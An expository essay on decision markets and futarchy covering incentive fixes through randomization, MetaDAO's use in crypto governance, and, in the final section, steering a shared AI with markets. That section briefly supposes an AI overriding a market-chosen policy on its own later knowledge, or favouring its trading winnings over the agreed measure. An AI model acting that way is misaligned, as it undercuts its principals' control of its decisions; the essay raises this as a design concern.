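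Suppose the market gives a launch a 30% chance of success and the alternative 60%. A trader knows the launch's true chance is 55%. The market pays her for improving the forecast's logarithmic score, but only if the decision-maker chooses the launch.

| Her report for the launch | Action taken | Her expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (true) | Alternative | 0 |
| 61% (false) | Launch | 0.127 |

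She does better by lying, and the decision-maker takes the action that is less likely to succeed.

Chen, Kash and colleagues showed that strict incentives for honesty require every action to have some chance of being chosen. One method is to divide each payment by the probability of the action taken. If the launch has a 5% chance, the market multiplies payments for launch forecasts by 20 when the launch happens. The trader then expects 0.135 from the truth and 0.127 from the lie, whatever probability her report gives the launch. The decision-maker must occasionally take an action it thinks is worse, and making this rarer requires larger payments. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a version in which people trade contracts instead of submitting scored forecasts. Their version has the same expected payoffs, though the variation in actual payoffs may differ.

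Few governments would agree to decide at random whether to start a war or dismiss a central banker. Chen and colleagues therefore also studied a decision-maker who asks a single expert to recommend an action, and found that this can reveal the best action without randomizing. But relying on one expert loses the market's main advantage, combining what many people know.

Hanson's compromise is to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise approve, because missing a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He concedes that this corrects only the estimate of what happens without the change, and that the market price conditional on adoption may still be biased.

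Randomizing occasionally also has little effect on the prices of ordinary contracts. If a coin toss decided whether to launch the 80-or-20 project in 5% of cases, the price of the launch contract would fall only from 80 to 78.5. Hanson has also suggested a separate contract that counts only when the coin decides. It would have the right price, 50, but a coin toss would lead to a launch in only 2.5% of cases. Traders would get a refund the other 97.5% of the time, so they might not bother to research the project.

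### Futarchy in use

In *My Best Idea* (2026), published 30 years after he first posted the idea, Hanson writes that it was hard to find organizations willing to try decision markets because organizations' decisions are usually political. Most recent trials have been in cryptocurrency. In *An Introduction to Futarchy*, Buterin (2014) saw decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) as a place to experiment quickly with new forms of governance. In most DAOs, holders of digital tokens vote on proposals, much as shareholders do. In *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, Weiss (2026) quotes the investor Ali Yahya's view that a decade of DAOs had shown direct democracy to be a bad idea.

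MetaDAO decides on proposals using markets instead of votes. According to BTC-ECHO's *Der META-Token im Investment-Check*, it started in November 2023. For every proposal, traders price the organization's token in two markets, one for the case where the proposal passes and one for the case where it fails. If the price is higher in the first market, the software carries out the proposal automatically.

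Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* gives examples of proposals that passed:

- a development contract worth at least $23,000 a month
- a pay package giving the founders 2% of the token supply for every $1 billion rise in the tokens' total market value, up to 10%, plus a salary of $90,000 a year
- an advisory role for Hanson, paid with 0.1% of the token supply over two years

BTC-ECHO also reports that MetaDAO's markets have forced treasuries to be liquidated and tokens to be destroyed against founders' wishes. According to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs by October 2026, an average of about $2.3 million each.

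These figures show that people are willing to use decision markets, but not that the markets choose well. When a proposal passes, nobody observes what the token would have been worth if the proposal had failed. Hanson's random rejections would help, because analysts could compare the proposals that went ahead with similar ones rejected at random.

DAOs are also an easy case for separating values from beliefs. As investors, token holders all want a higher price, so they have little need to vote on values. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can still raise the pass price above the fail price without creating matching value, and concludes that a secure system needs human reviewers. Hanson had considered one possible tactic, in which somebody commits to causing damage if the decision goes against them. He thought this unlikely to work against a whole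 nation, but it is much easier to threaten an organization that has only $2 million.

### Steering a shared AI with markets

The closest work on AI is *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), which simulates learning agents with different information about a decision. The agents reported probabilities in a decision market, and a scoring rule that rewards honesty helped them learn. In a contextual bandit problem, a system repeatedly sees some facts, picks an action and learns the result of that action only. Because the reward is fixed, the simulations test how well a market combines beliefs, not how principals with different goals would agree on a measure.

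To apply futarchy to a shared AI, its principals could agree on priority weights, define a measurable version of each principal's interests, and let traders estimate the weighted sum under different policies. They could not open a market before every action. For small government decisions, Hanson proposes that the market approve a general rule, such as how to choose among all proposed stadiums. Similarly, traders could choose between two policies for the security system and leave the daily decisions to the AI.

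An AI that knows more than the traders would bring back the selection problem. If it could reject a policy after the market closed because of something it had since learned, the policy's price would reflect only the cases in which the AI went ahead. The principals could require the AI to publish what it knows before the market closes and then follow the market's result, or they could let it trade as well. If it traded, they would have to make sure that it gave more weight to the agreed measure than to its winnings.
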